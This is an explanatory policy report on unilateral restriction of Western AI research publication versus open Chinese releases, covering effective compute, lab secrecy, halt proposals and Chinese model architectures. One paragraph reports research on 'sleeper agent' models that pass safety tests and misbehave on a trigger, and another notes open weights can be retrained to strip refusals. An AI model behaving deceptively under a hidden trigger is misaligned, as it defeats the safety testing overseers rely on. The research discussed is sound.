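# Restricting AI research publication in the West while Chinese labs publish openly

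## What could be restricted, and what do Western labs already hold back?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research reaches the public mainly as papers that explain how a system works and files that contain the system itself. Companies now do most of the work on the most capable, or frontier, models. Through the 2010s they published much of what they learned, and large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, grew out of that shared research. Some people in the United States and allied countries now want governments or companies to publish less so that rivals, especially China, do not benefit. Meanwhile, Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot and Z.ai give away strong models and describe them in detailed papers.

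A publication restriction is unilateral when one country or bloc adopts it while its rivals adopt none. Its potential effect depends on what it covers and on how much Western labs already withhold, because a new rule can only affect what they still publish.

### What a recipient can do with each release

Developers train a language model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. The computing power used to train and run a model is called compute.

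A methods paper explains how to build something, but readers still have to build it themselves. The best-known example is *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* how the paper's wide circulation sped up the whole field, including OpenAI's work on its GPT models. But OpenAI still had to hire engineers, gather text and pay for chips, and a reader with none of those resources could do little with the paper.

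Releasing training code spares recipients some of the engineering. They can rerun the developer's procedure, or change one piece of it, without guessing at details that papers leave out, but they still need the compute. A public consortium in Switzerland released the training code, data and weights for its national model, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A foreign university with a supercomputer could use these to repeat the run with more text in its own language.

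Outsiders with access to a model's training data can train a different model on it or check what went into the original. Companies rarely release this data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM is the only one of 13 large developers to give enough detail for external researchers to replicate its training data, and that it also gives auditors access to the data.

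Open weights are parameters that anyone may download and run, whether or not the developer also releases the data and training code. Developers usually do not release these. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the description of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Because the developer has already spent the training compute, a recipient needs only hardware to run the model on. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a good laptop has. The recipient can also train the model further, for instance to make it better at one job or to remove its refusals. Anyone who inspects the files can see the model's design, but not how the developer arrived at it or which experiments failed.

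Safety results are findings about how models go wrong and how to test or correct them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites 2024 research that demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests and then misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Other labs can use that finding to look for hidden triggers in their own models, but a saboteur can also use it to plant one.

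### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Proposals to withhold methods mostly concern techniques that let training need less compute. These techniques raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it is what matters when two labs with different methods compete.

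Suppose lab A has 100 units of compute and lab B has 50, and both use the same methods. A then finds a technique that reaches the same capability with half the compute, so its 100 units do the work of 200. If A publishes the technique, B's 50 units do the work of 100, and A's lead stays at two to one. If A withholds it and B finds no improvement of its own, A's lead grows to four to one. If B finds a different technique that makes its compute 1.5 times as effective, B has 75 effective units and A leads by about 2.7 to one. The case for withholding methods depends on the size of that extra lead and how many months B takes to close it.

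Some techniques consist of years of accumulated engineering, while others can be explained in a sentence. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat an earlier 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute, because they had trained theirs on more than four times as much text. If DeepMind had withheld this finding, it would have been an algorithmic secret (an unpublished insight about how to design or train a model) that one engineer could explain to another in a short conversation.

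### How know-how leaves a lab

Publication is the most visible way knowledge leaves a lab, but staff also take it with them when they change employers, which they do often. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over a twelve-month period, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the firm Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI in June 2026.

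Theft is another route. A thief can take either methods or weights, and stolen methods can matter even without the weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers.

A developer can distill somebody else's model without breaking into it, by sending it large numbers of questions, often through ordinary paid access, and training a new model on the answers. Finally, a second team may discover the same thing through its own experiments. A rule about publication directly affects only publication, so its value depends on how quickly the same knowledge spreads through the other four routes.

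### What Western labs already withhold

For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics with high pay and a promise that they could go on publishing. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led companies to reconsider. Albergotti reported that by early 2024 leading companies were asking employees to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. Google had disclosed little about how Gemini works, and OpenAI released very little about its most advanced work. Anthropic said that it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. The head of one major AI company reacted with disbelief when Albergotti asked about plans to publish its discoveries. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers, but that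 these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not profit from them. According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publication and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one of them said, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

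Former DeepMind researchers said the lab's embargo also held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such findings would not help a rival train models more cheaply, so companies have reasons for withholding research beyond those in the debate about China. Some also try to limit what outsiders publish about their models. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over external evaluators' publications out of concern for trade secrets.

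Labs hold back whole models too. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and the company planned to keep it internal for months. Google's engineers were using a coding assistant that was trained on the company's proprietary data and unavailable to customers. AI Frontiers argues that a company whose AI speeds up research has little commercial reason to sell the same help to competitors. Withholding a model goes further than keeping its weights closed, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query.

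Western labs have a mixed record on releasing weights. Meta was for years the main exception to the trend, publishing its research and letting almost anyone use its Llama models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that open source was the better path for AI. Meta later released the weights for Llama 4 but no technical report, as Stanford HAI notes. A year after the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

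OpenAI moved partway toward openness when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It withheld the training data and code, and kept its strongest models closed. In September 2026 Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that another "major US lab", which he did not name, had returned to open weights over the summer.

There are two measures of what labs hold back, but neither quite fits the debate over restriction. The first is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile each year. They score developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model, from training data to economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most opaque about training data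 and training compute. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, also American, each scored 14.

Part of that fall occurred because the researchers revised their indicators for the 2025 edition and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. These included Alibaba and DeepSeek, which release weights but disclose little about many other matters. The changes at individual companies are more informative, though the new indicators affect those scores too. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. Of the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second-to-last in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Meta was one of seven companies that submitted a report on their own model,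 so its low score was not due to outsiders overlooking its documents. Many of the index's questions concern matters such as energy use, risk and social effects, which a rival lab could not use to build a better model, so a low score is evidence that a company is closed but only indirect evidence that it is hiding techniques.

The other measurement counts papers from AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. The Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues posted it as a preprint on bioRxiv in July 2026, and Celina Zhao described it in a *Science* article that the blog Roughly Daily reproduces at length. The team identified all 317 AI unicorns that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually mark a leading role. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*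 (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same preprint, gives the criterion as first or corresponding author. The team found 2,077 publications, made up of 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints.

More than half the companies had never led a qualifying paper, and together the companies accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. Citations were even more concentrated, with the top 5% of firms receiving over 90% of them and OpenAI alone nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers. Chinese firms consistently published more than American ones.

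The numbers are striking, but they don't show that AI companies in general have stopped sharing their research. The count excludes Google and Meta, two of the largest corporate publishers, because they are publicly traded and therefore not unicorns. Many unicorns presumably sell products built on other people's models and have no new method to describe. The team also did not count blog posts or company technical reports, where many AI firms now announce their work, as Avijit Ghosh of the model-hosting company Hugging Face pointed out to Zhao. Ghosh thinks the better test is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its work and build on it.

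Zhao's other interviewees explained why AI companies might withhold research. A drug company can publish a discovery and rely on its patent. AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosure, said Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas. Google patented aspects of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubted that anybody pays Google for it. The technique that would help a Chinese lab most is probably also the one that would most help a Western competitor, so a Western company already has a strong motive to hide it. New government restrictions would then fall mainly on work that companies consider safe to share, university research, and open weights.

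### Three different aims

People who favour restriction want different things from it, and a measure that serves one purpose can fail at another.

Some supporters of restriction want to keep a national lead. AI Frontiers calls the unreleased models inside American labs the country's "greatest technological advantage", and its main concern is that China will steal them. For this goal, the relevant measure is lag, the time a follower takes to match a capability after it first appears at the frontier. A restriction succeeds if it lengthens a rival state's lag by enough to matter without slowing the leader by as much. China has engineers and large data centres, so it can use a published methods paper.

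Others want to keep dangerous tools from criminals and terrorists. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley whom Albergotti quotes, argues that sophisticated attackers can download an open model, disable its safety features and adapt it to many kinds of abuse. Few such groups could train a frontier model from a paper, so the release of weights matters most. The model's nationality matters little, because a criminal who cannot get an American model can use a Chinese one of similar ability. In this debate, the Chinese model is called a substitute, meaning a model or method that gives an actor about the same capability as the one withheld.

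A third group would like AI to advance more slowly everywhere. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Zhao that AI research risks speeding up the development of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. Leading developers have also begun to discuss a slowdown. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help to coordinate one. People with this aim would judge restrictions by how much they slow the most advanced AI, whoever develops it. If secrecy stops OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from learning from one another, that is a loss for someone who wants a national lead but a gain for someone who wants a slowdown.

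## Why restrict publication if a rival does not?

A government that wants to keep a national lead can restrict its own labs but not its rival's. Supporters of acting alone accept this but argue that restricting publication still helps. They think a cheaper way to train models is most valuable to the country that found it while no one else has it. Publishing the method gives away that advantage and gets nothing in return, whether or not the rival publishes its own discoveries.

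### One secret method

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute, the rival has 1, and the leader's researchers find a method that triples efficiency. If they publish it, effective compute is 30 units to 3, still ten to one. If they keep it secret, it is 30 to 1, which triples the leader's advantage until the rival finds the method. The starting ratio is close to one estimate for the United States and China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, cites a study in which tighter chip controls leave America with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

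That ratio can be converted into time by calculating how long the rival would need to reach the 3 effective units that publication would have given it at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a trend in which the compute behind notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A rival whose compute grew at that pace would need a little over nine months, or about five if its researchers also found unrelated improvements that tripled efficiency every year. A single secret of this size therefore gives a lead of months, and a lead of years would take a succession of them.

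### What the rival's openness changes

Chinese labs publish many of their methods, but this doesn't make Western secrecy pointless, because Western labs can read that work without sharing their own.

Suppose the rival finds a different method that also triples efficiency, and publishes it. The leader combines the two methods and has 90 effective units, while the rival has only its own method and 3 units, a ratio of 30 to 1. If the leader had published too, the rival would have 9 units and the ratio would be 10 to 1. Secrecy still triples the leader's advantage, as it did before the rival published anything.

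American labs read Chinese work. In a January 2025 essay excerpted by BGR, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that labs in both countries would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations, to the extent that American labs hadn't already found them. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese labs' papers and technical reports.

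A rival's open publication cancels the benefit of secrecy only where the published work replaces what the leader withheld. Suppose the leader has 10 units of computing power, the rival has 1, and the leader's secret method triples efficiency. If the rival publishes a method that achieves the same saving, and using both brings no further gain, the leader has the equivalent of 30 units and the rival 3. The lead is ten to one, as it would be without the secret. If the rival's method only doubles efficiency, the lead is fifteen to one. The benefit of secrecy therefore depends on how closely Chinese publications overlap with unpublished Western work, which counts of Chinese papers or model downloads do not measure.

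Free-riding of this kind also lasts only while the rival keeps publishing. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported in October on a Chinese proposal to restrict technology exports on national security grounds.

### Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in 2024 in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected American companies, perhaps by 2027, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He thought they were protecting the insights needed to build it about as well as an ordinary software start-up would.

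Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were raising compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. He expected several years of such gains between 2024 and AGI, so a country that kept them to itself could have an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought export controls on Nvidia's chips raised Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold. The United States was accepting large commercial losses to impose that handicap while, in his view, it leaked algorithmic secrets worth just as much.

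He also thought some secrets would do more than multiply compute. Developers were running short of text to train on, and he expected that simply enlarging existing models would stop working. Labs were trying to get around this with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and with text that models generate themselves. A rival without the solution would be stuck however many chips it bought, in which case the worked example understates the value of secrecy.

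Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly for safety. He argued that a leader with a one- or two-year advantage could spend six months making sure a dangerous system was under control, but would have to race if its advantage were only one or two months.

He was concerned with theft and loose talk, however, not publication. He wrote that "everything was published" until a couple of years earlier, which was why many companies had fairly good models, but that the leading labs had since stopped publishing their advances. He asked for vetting and surveillance of staff, isolated data centres and eventually government-run security. He thought secrets could be kept because only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. He gave the example of trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

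To the objection that security would slow American research, Aschenbrenner replied that progress at 90% speed with an edge is better than full speed with none. In the worked example, this is true only if the secret holds. At 90% speed, the leader's efficiency rises about 2.7-fold in the time it would otherwise have tripled. If the rival doesn't find the method, the leader is ahead in effective compute by 27 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 under publication. If the rival finds it anyway, the lead is 27 to 3, or 9 to 1, which is slightly worse than under publication.

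Aschenbrenner cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work in a reactor. Leo Szilard, a fellow physicist, pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year Walther Bothe measured the same property in Heidelberg but got the wrong result. German scientists had no American figure to check his against, so they turned from graphite to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed the German bomb project.

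The story shows that one unpublished number can matter a lot, but the secrecy worked only because Bothe got the measurement wrong. He had already thought of the experiment, and a correct result would have given Germany everything Fermi withheld. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that physicists had also published the underlying science freely over the preceding decades. Similarly, the transformer and the main facts about how to scale it up were public by 2024, so companies building language models could withhold only later work.

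Events since 2024 do not settle whether he was right. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they could protect their secrets, and China to stay competitive if they could not. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". Leaks could explain such a short lead, but so could independent discovery, smuggled chips or distillation. In Senate testimony in April 2026, the policy researcher Helen Toner said that American companies were vulnerable to hacking and to insiders. She also called Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy as though their advances came only from theft.

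### Researchers who want a halt

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building AI far more capable than people. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they write that governments and developers "may need to restrict what information can be published", especially the riskiest algorithmic secrets. They argue that such secrets allow people to train powerful models with fewer resources or to gain capabilities that nobody had before.

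The sentence comes from Barnett and Scher's plan for an international halt, in which countries would build the means to stop frontier development everywhere, mainly by monitoring specialised chips. Each efficiency gain makes a halt harder to enforce because a hidden project then needs fewer chips. In the worked example, a supporter of a halt would be glad that secrecy keeps the rival at 1 unit but would still object to the leader's 30.

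Barnett and Scher also discuss a future in which the US government races to build advanced AI first and control it alone. They write that open models and published training techniques will clearly help other nations catch up in that race, and they list when and how to restrict such releases as a research question. But they do not endorse racing for unilateral advantage, which they consider highly dangerous. Most advocates of unilateral restriction also argue that publication helps other nations catch up, but they do so in pursuit of the advantage that Barnett and Scher reject as a goal.

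Two later proposals also tie research limits to an agreement between countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban research that makes AI more efficient to train, because capabilities would otherwise keep rising even if nobody used more compute. It suggests that countries could begin with domestic limits on publishing and funding research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes controlling algorithms and data somewhat as governments control advanced chips, by preventing the spread of what leading organisations have today. It concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. But it argues that even if foreign states have already taken some secrets, those may lag behind the frontier, and the states could keep them from spreading further.

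*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) takes a less hopeful view of controlling breakthroughs at the source. This would let governments leave the users of AI alone, but regulators would struggle to know which ideas to control, particularly once progress comes from many directions at once. Researchers would have to register promising ideas with the state, which would burden them and invite abuse. The paper concludes from the history of nuclear secrecy that states can control information in some circumstances, though probably not for long.

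### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

Anthropic's paper, published on 14 May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and in the other the two countries are nearly level. The company thinks democracies should set the rules for a technology that could automate repression and shift the military balance. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to skip safety work. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the measures it recommends would also help its own business.

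The paper recommends that the US government punish and deter distillation, promote exports of American AI, and tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including access through foreign data centres. It does not recommend any limit on publication. It says Chinese labs have stayed close because of talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and large-scale distillation, and does not list reading American papers as a reason.

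Amodei has worried about algorithmic secrets. Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* quotes him as saying that some are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was again asking for help against spies. Anthropic already keeps its capabilities research private for commercial reasons, so it does not need a rule requiring it to.

The paper nevertheless contains an argument that advocates of secrecy could use. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute". They multiply compute as the worked example describes. They also depend on it, because researchers find them by running experiments, and a lab with more chips can run more. If that is right, a rival with few chips will be slow to rediscover what the leader withholds, so secrets will last longer. But by the same reasoning, the leader will keep finding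 new methods whether or not it publishes the old ones, and Anthropic relies on this to argue for chip controls.

### Who gains most from a published method

The worked example assumes that a method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount and that more effective compute always makes a model more useful. Two studies are relevant to these assumptions.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple theoretical model of what happens as training gets cheaper. A developer invests *i* dollars. The function *f*ₕ gives the number of operations that money buys, which depends on hardware prices, and *f*ₐ gives the performance those operations yield, which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Performance is therefore *p = f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time.

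The improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify images from a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that developers can get a better model for a given budget, which helps the one with the largest budget move further ahead.

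Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, all working toward the same new capability. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches it first, then the company and finally the individual. By the time the others reach it, the large investor has developed something better. Amodei described the same pattern at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. He said the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, but companies were spending about ten times more each year because more chips always produced a better model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that leading American companies make efficiency gains continually, so a Chinese efficiency gain does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

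A leader with ten times the compute can publish everything and still reach each new capability first, which weakens the fear that publication lets a rival take the lead. It does not refute the case for secrecy, because the three-developer example assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. When Pilz and colleagues drop that assumption, they conclude that unpublished advances extend the leader's advantage.

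They also describe conditions in which a follower gains ground. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, and a better one is hardly more useful. Once the leader nears such a ceiling, further efficiency gains mostly help everyone else reach it. If a military task has a ceiling, a published method could let the rival catch up on that task. A government may also care less about who is ahead than about whether the rival can do something dangerous at all, and publication lets the rival do it sooner. The model's curves are illustrations, not measurements, so they can't be used to estimate how large any of these effects are.

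Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, wanted to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For any two training methods, they measured how much less compute the newer one needs to match the older, and whether that saving changes as compute grows.

Researchers first took a small transformer, replaced its modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same score. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the combination delivered only 7.9-fold because the methods' benefits overlap. At least at this small scale, a withheld technique is worth less to a rival that already has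 several others, and published Chinese methods can more easily replace part of what Western labs withhold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the compute used for notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching to an early form of transformer improved compute efficiency 352-fold. DeepMind's 2022 finding about balancing model size against training text multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and DeepMind's finding make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations,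 they estimate that all the progress might amount to only 20-fold.

A developer with little compute therefore gains much less from reading about such methods. Suppose the method in the worked example triples efficiency at 10 units of compute but only doubles it at 1 unit. If the leader publishes, it has 30 units of effective compute to the rival's 2, so its advantage grows from tenfold to fifteenfold. Secrecy would still make the advantage thirtyfold, but that is now twice what the leader would have under publication, rather than three times.

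The size of this effect depends on how little compute the rival has. The 20-fold and 3,360-fold estimates are for compute levels about six orders of magnitude apart. If the gain rises smoothly between them, a developer with a tenth of the 2023 compute would still get an improvement of roughly 1,450-fold. A Chinese company with a tenth of an American company's compute would therefore get a little less than half as much benefit from a decade of published methods, while a hobbyist or university group would get far less.

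These figures are uncertain. The largest models in the experiments were tiny by 2023 standards, and the main figures come from extending a trend across several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change them greatly. The team did not run experiments on training data, and the study covers only the period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The team cites an estimate that the shift to such models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute.

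Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small trial, so developers may have to spend heavily before they can tell that it works. A rival with few chips could test such a method, see little improvement and drop it. If a richer lab published its results, the rival would learn that the method was worth the expense.

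## What do Chinese labs publish, and how much of it builds on Western work?

The West's potential gain from secrecy depends partly on how much Chinese labs reveal and how much they rely on Western publications.

### What the four labs have released

The best-known Chinese developers of open models are DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, followed closely by two start-ups, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared one major 2025 model from each. For these models, all four labs released weights, architecture and code, and published a technical report within three weeks of launch.

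Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model below uses only a small part of its parameters on any one token.

| Lab | Model (2025) | Total parameters | Used per token | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (largest) | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
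| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |

The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and resell the models. Moonshot's version also requires very large commercial users to credit Kimi. The labs were stricter in 2024, when Alibaba limited some Qwen2.5 models to research and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3.

The 2026 models are much bigger. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is also open, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) puts it far ahead of other open models on a test of advanced scientific problems. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter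 Qwen3.8 in July and promised to release its weights soon.

Besides K3's weights and a report, Moonshot published fast attention code, a library for communication between chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But it did not release the training datasets, only a description of how it collected them, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out.

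DeepSeek is similarly selective. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the equations for the model's attention layers and the exact coefficients for its optimizer, and includes advice to chip designers. Anyone can download the model and the code that runs it. DeepSeek has not released the roughly 33 trillion tokens it trained V4-Pro on, or everything else needed to repeat the run.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that companies can release a general model and keep private the versions adapted to their own products. This is another reason not to assume that the labs publish everything they know. ByteDance, whose Doubao model the other labs fear, keeps its frontier work closed.

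### Why they publish

Open release can make commercial sense for a company short of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, but it still planned to publish the weights. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing them lets other organisations run K3 on their own hardware, which spreads the model further than Moonshot could alone. Alibaba can earn money when customers run Qwen on its cloud, but DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether any of these strategies will pay in the long run.

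Companies also get free testing from outside developers. Lambert found that even Meituan, a delivery company, releases general-purpose models, partly because outsiders find the models' weaknesses. Even after asking the labs why they give away their best models, he found it hard to separate self-interest from a sincere wish to support other developers.

Publishing openly helps labs recruit, because researchers gain standing in the field when others use their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their innovations, and that openness makes a company attractive to talent. Students make up a large share of the core contributors at the labs Lambert visited, and researchers often move between labs, so a well-regarded technical report presumably helps a lab hire. Competition also pushes labs to release models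 openly. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

The Chinese government encourages this openness. It endorsed open source in its 2017 AI plan, and a recent policy document asked academic institutions to consider counting open-source contributions alongside publications. The USCC, which advises the US Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that open models also serve industrial policy by making AI cheap to use in factories, logistics and robots. State media promote open models as a benefit to developing countries. In *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), People's Daily contrasts using these models with paying to train one from scratch.

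The Chinese government encourages openness but does not appear to direct the labs' work. Meinhardt and colleagues found little sign of direct state support for DeepSeek before its V3 model attracted attention, and Lambert saw no sign that senior officials influenced technical decisions. Beijing could still end the openness, and it has begun drafting its own export controls. But the labs' commercial reasons for publishing don't depend on Western labs doing the same, so Western secrecy alone would probably not stop them from publishing.

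### DeepSeek's compressed attention memory

Many Chinese labs first built their language models on Meta's Llama, using its weights and design. DeepSeek's later models differ more from Western ones, and its best-known change is to how a model keeps track of earlier text.

To choose the next token, a transformer compares the current token with earlier ones. For each earlier token, it stores a key, which it uses to judge the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the content it may draw on. Storing these in a key-value cache saves the model from recalculating them at each step, but the cache takes up more of the chip's memory as the text grows.

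The usual design splits attention among many "heads", each with its own keys and values. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, one layer stores 32,768 numbers per token. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed that all the heads share one key and one value, which cuts this to 256 numbers but tends to make the model somewhat worse. In 2023 other Google researchers published a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one key and one value, so eight groups need 2,048 numbers.

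DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values together, in its V2 model of May 2024. The model multiplies its representation of each token by a learned matrix to produce 512 numbers, and stores these with 64 more that help record position. Each layer therefore stores 576 numbers per token, about a fifty-seventh as many as the full keys and values would need. Each head still has its own key and value, which it recovers from the stored numbers using further learned matrices. Engineers can merge these matrices with neighbouring calculations, so the chip never has to write out the full keys and values.

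This mostly makes a model cheaper to run. It has less effect on initial training, which processes whole passages at once and doesn't need the cache. It helps more in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write long answers before anyone can score them.

Western developers have since used the design. The French company Mistral adopted it in Mistral Large 3, which was released in December 2025 and has an architecture very close to DeepSeek-V3's. American labs that keep their designs secret may also use it, but outsiders cannot tell.

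### Many small experts

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design saves computation in training as well. An ordinary, or dense, network uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some layers into separate blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token only to the experts it scores highest. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about 3%, so each token needs roughly as much computation as in a dense model of 49 billion parameters. The chips still have to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory.

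Robert Jacobs, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described the basic idea of mixture-of-experts models in 1991. Shazeer and others at Google applied it to very large language models in 2017. In December 2023, Mistral released Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model with a few large experts.

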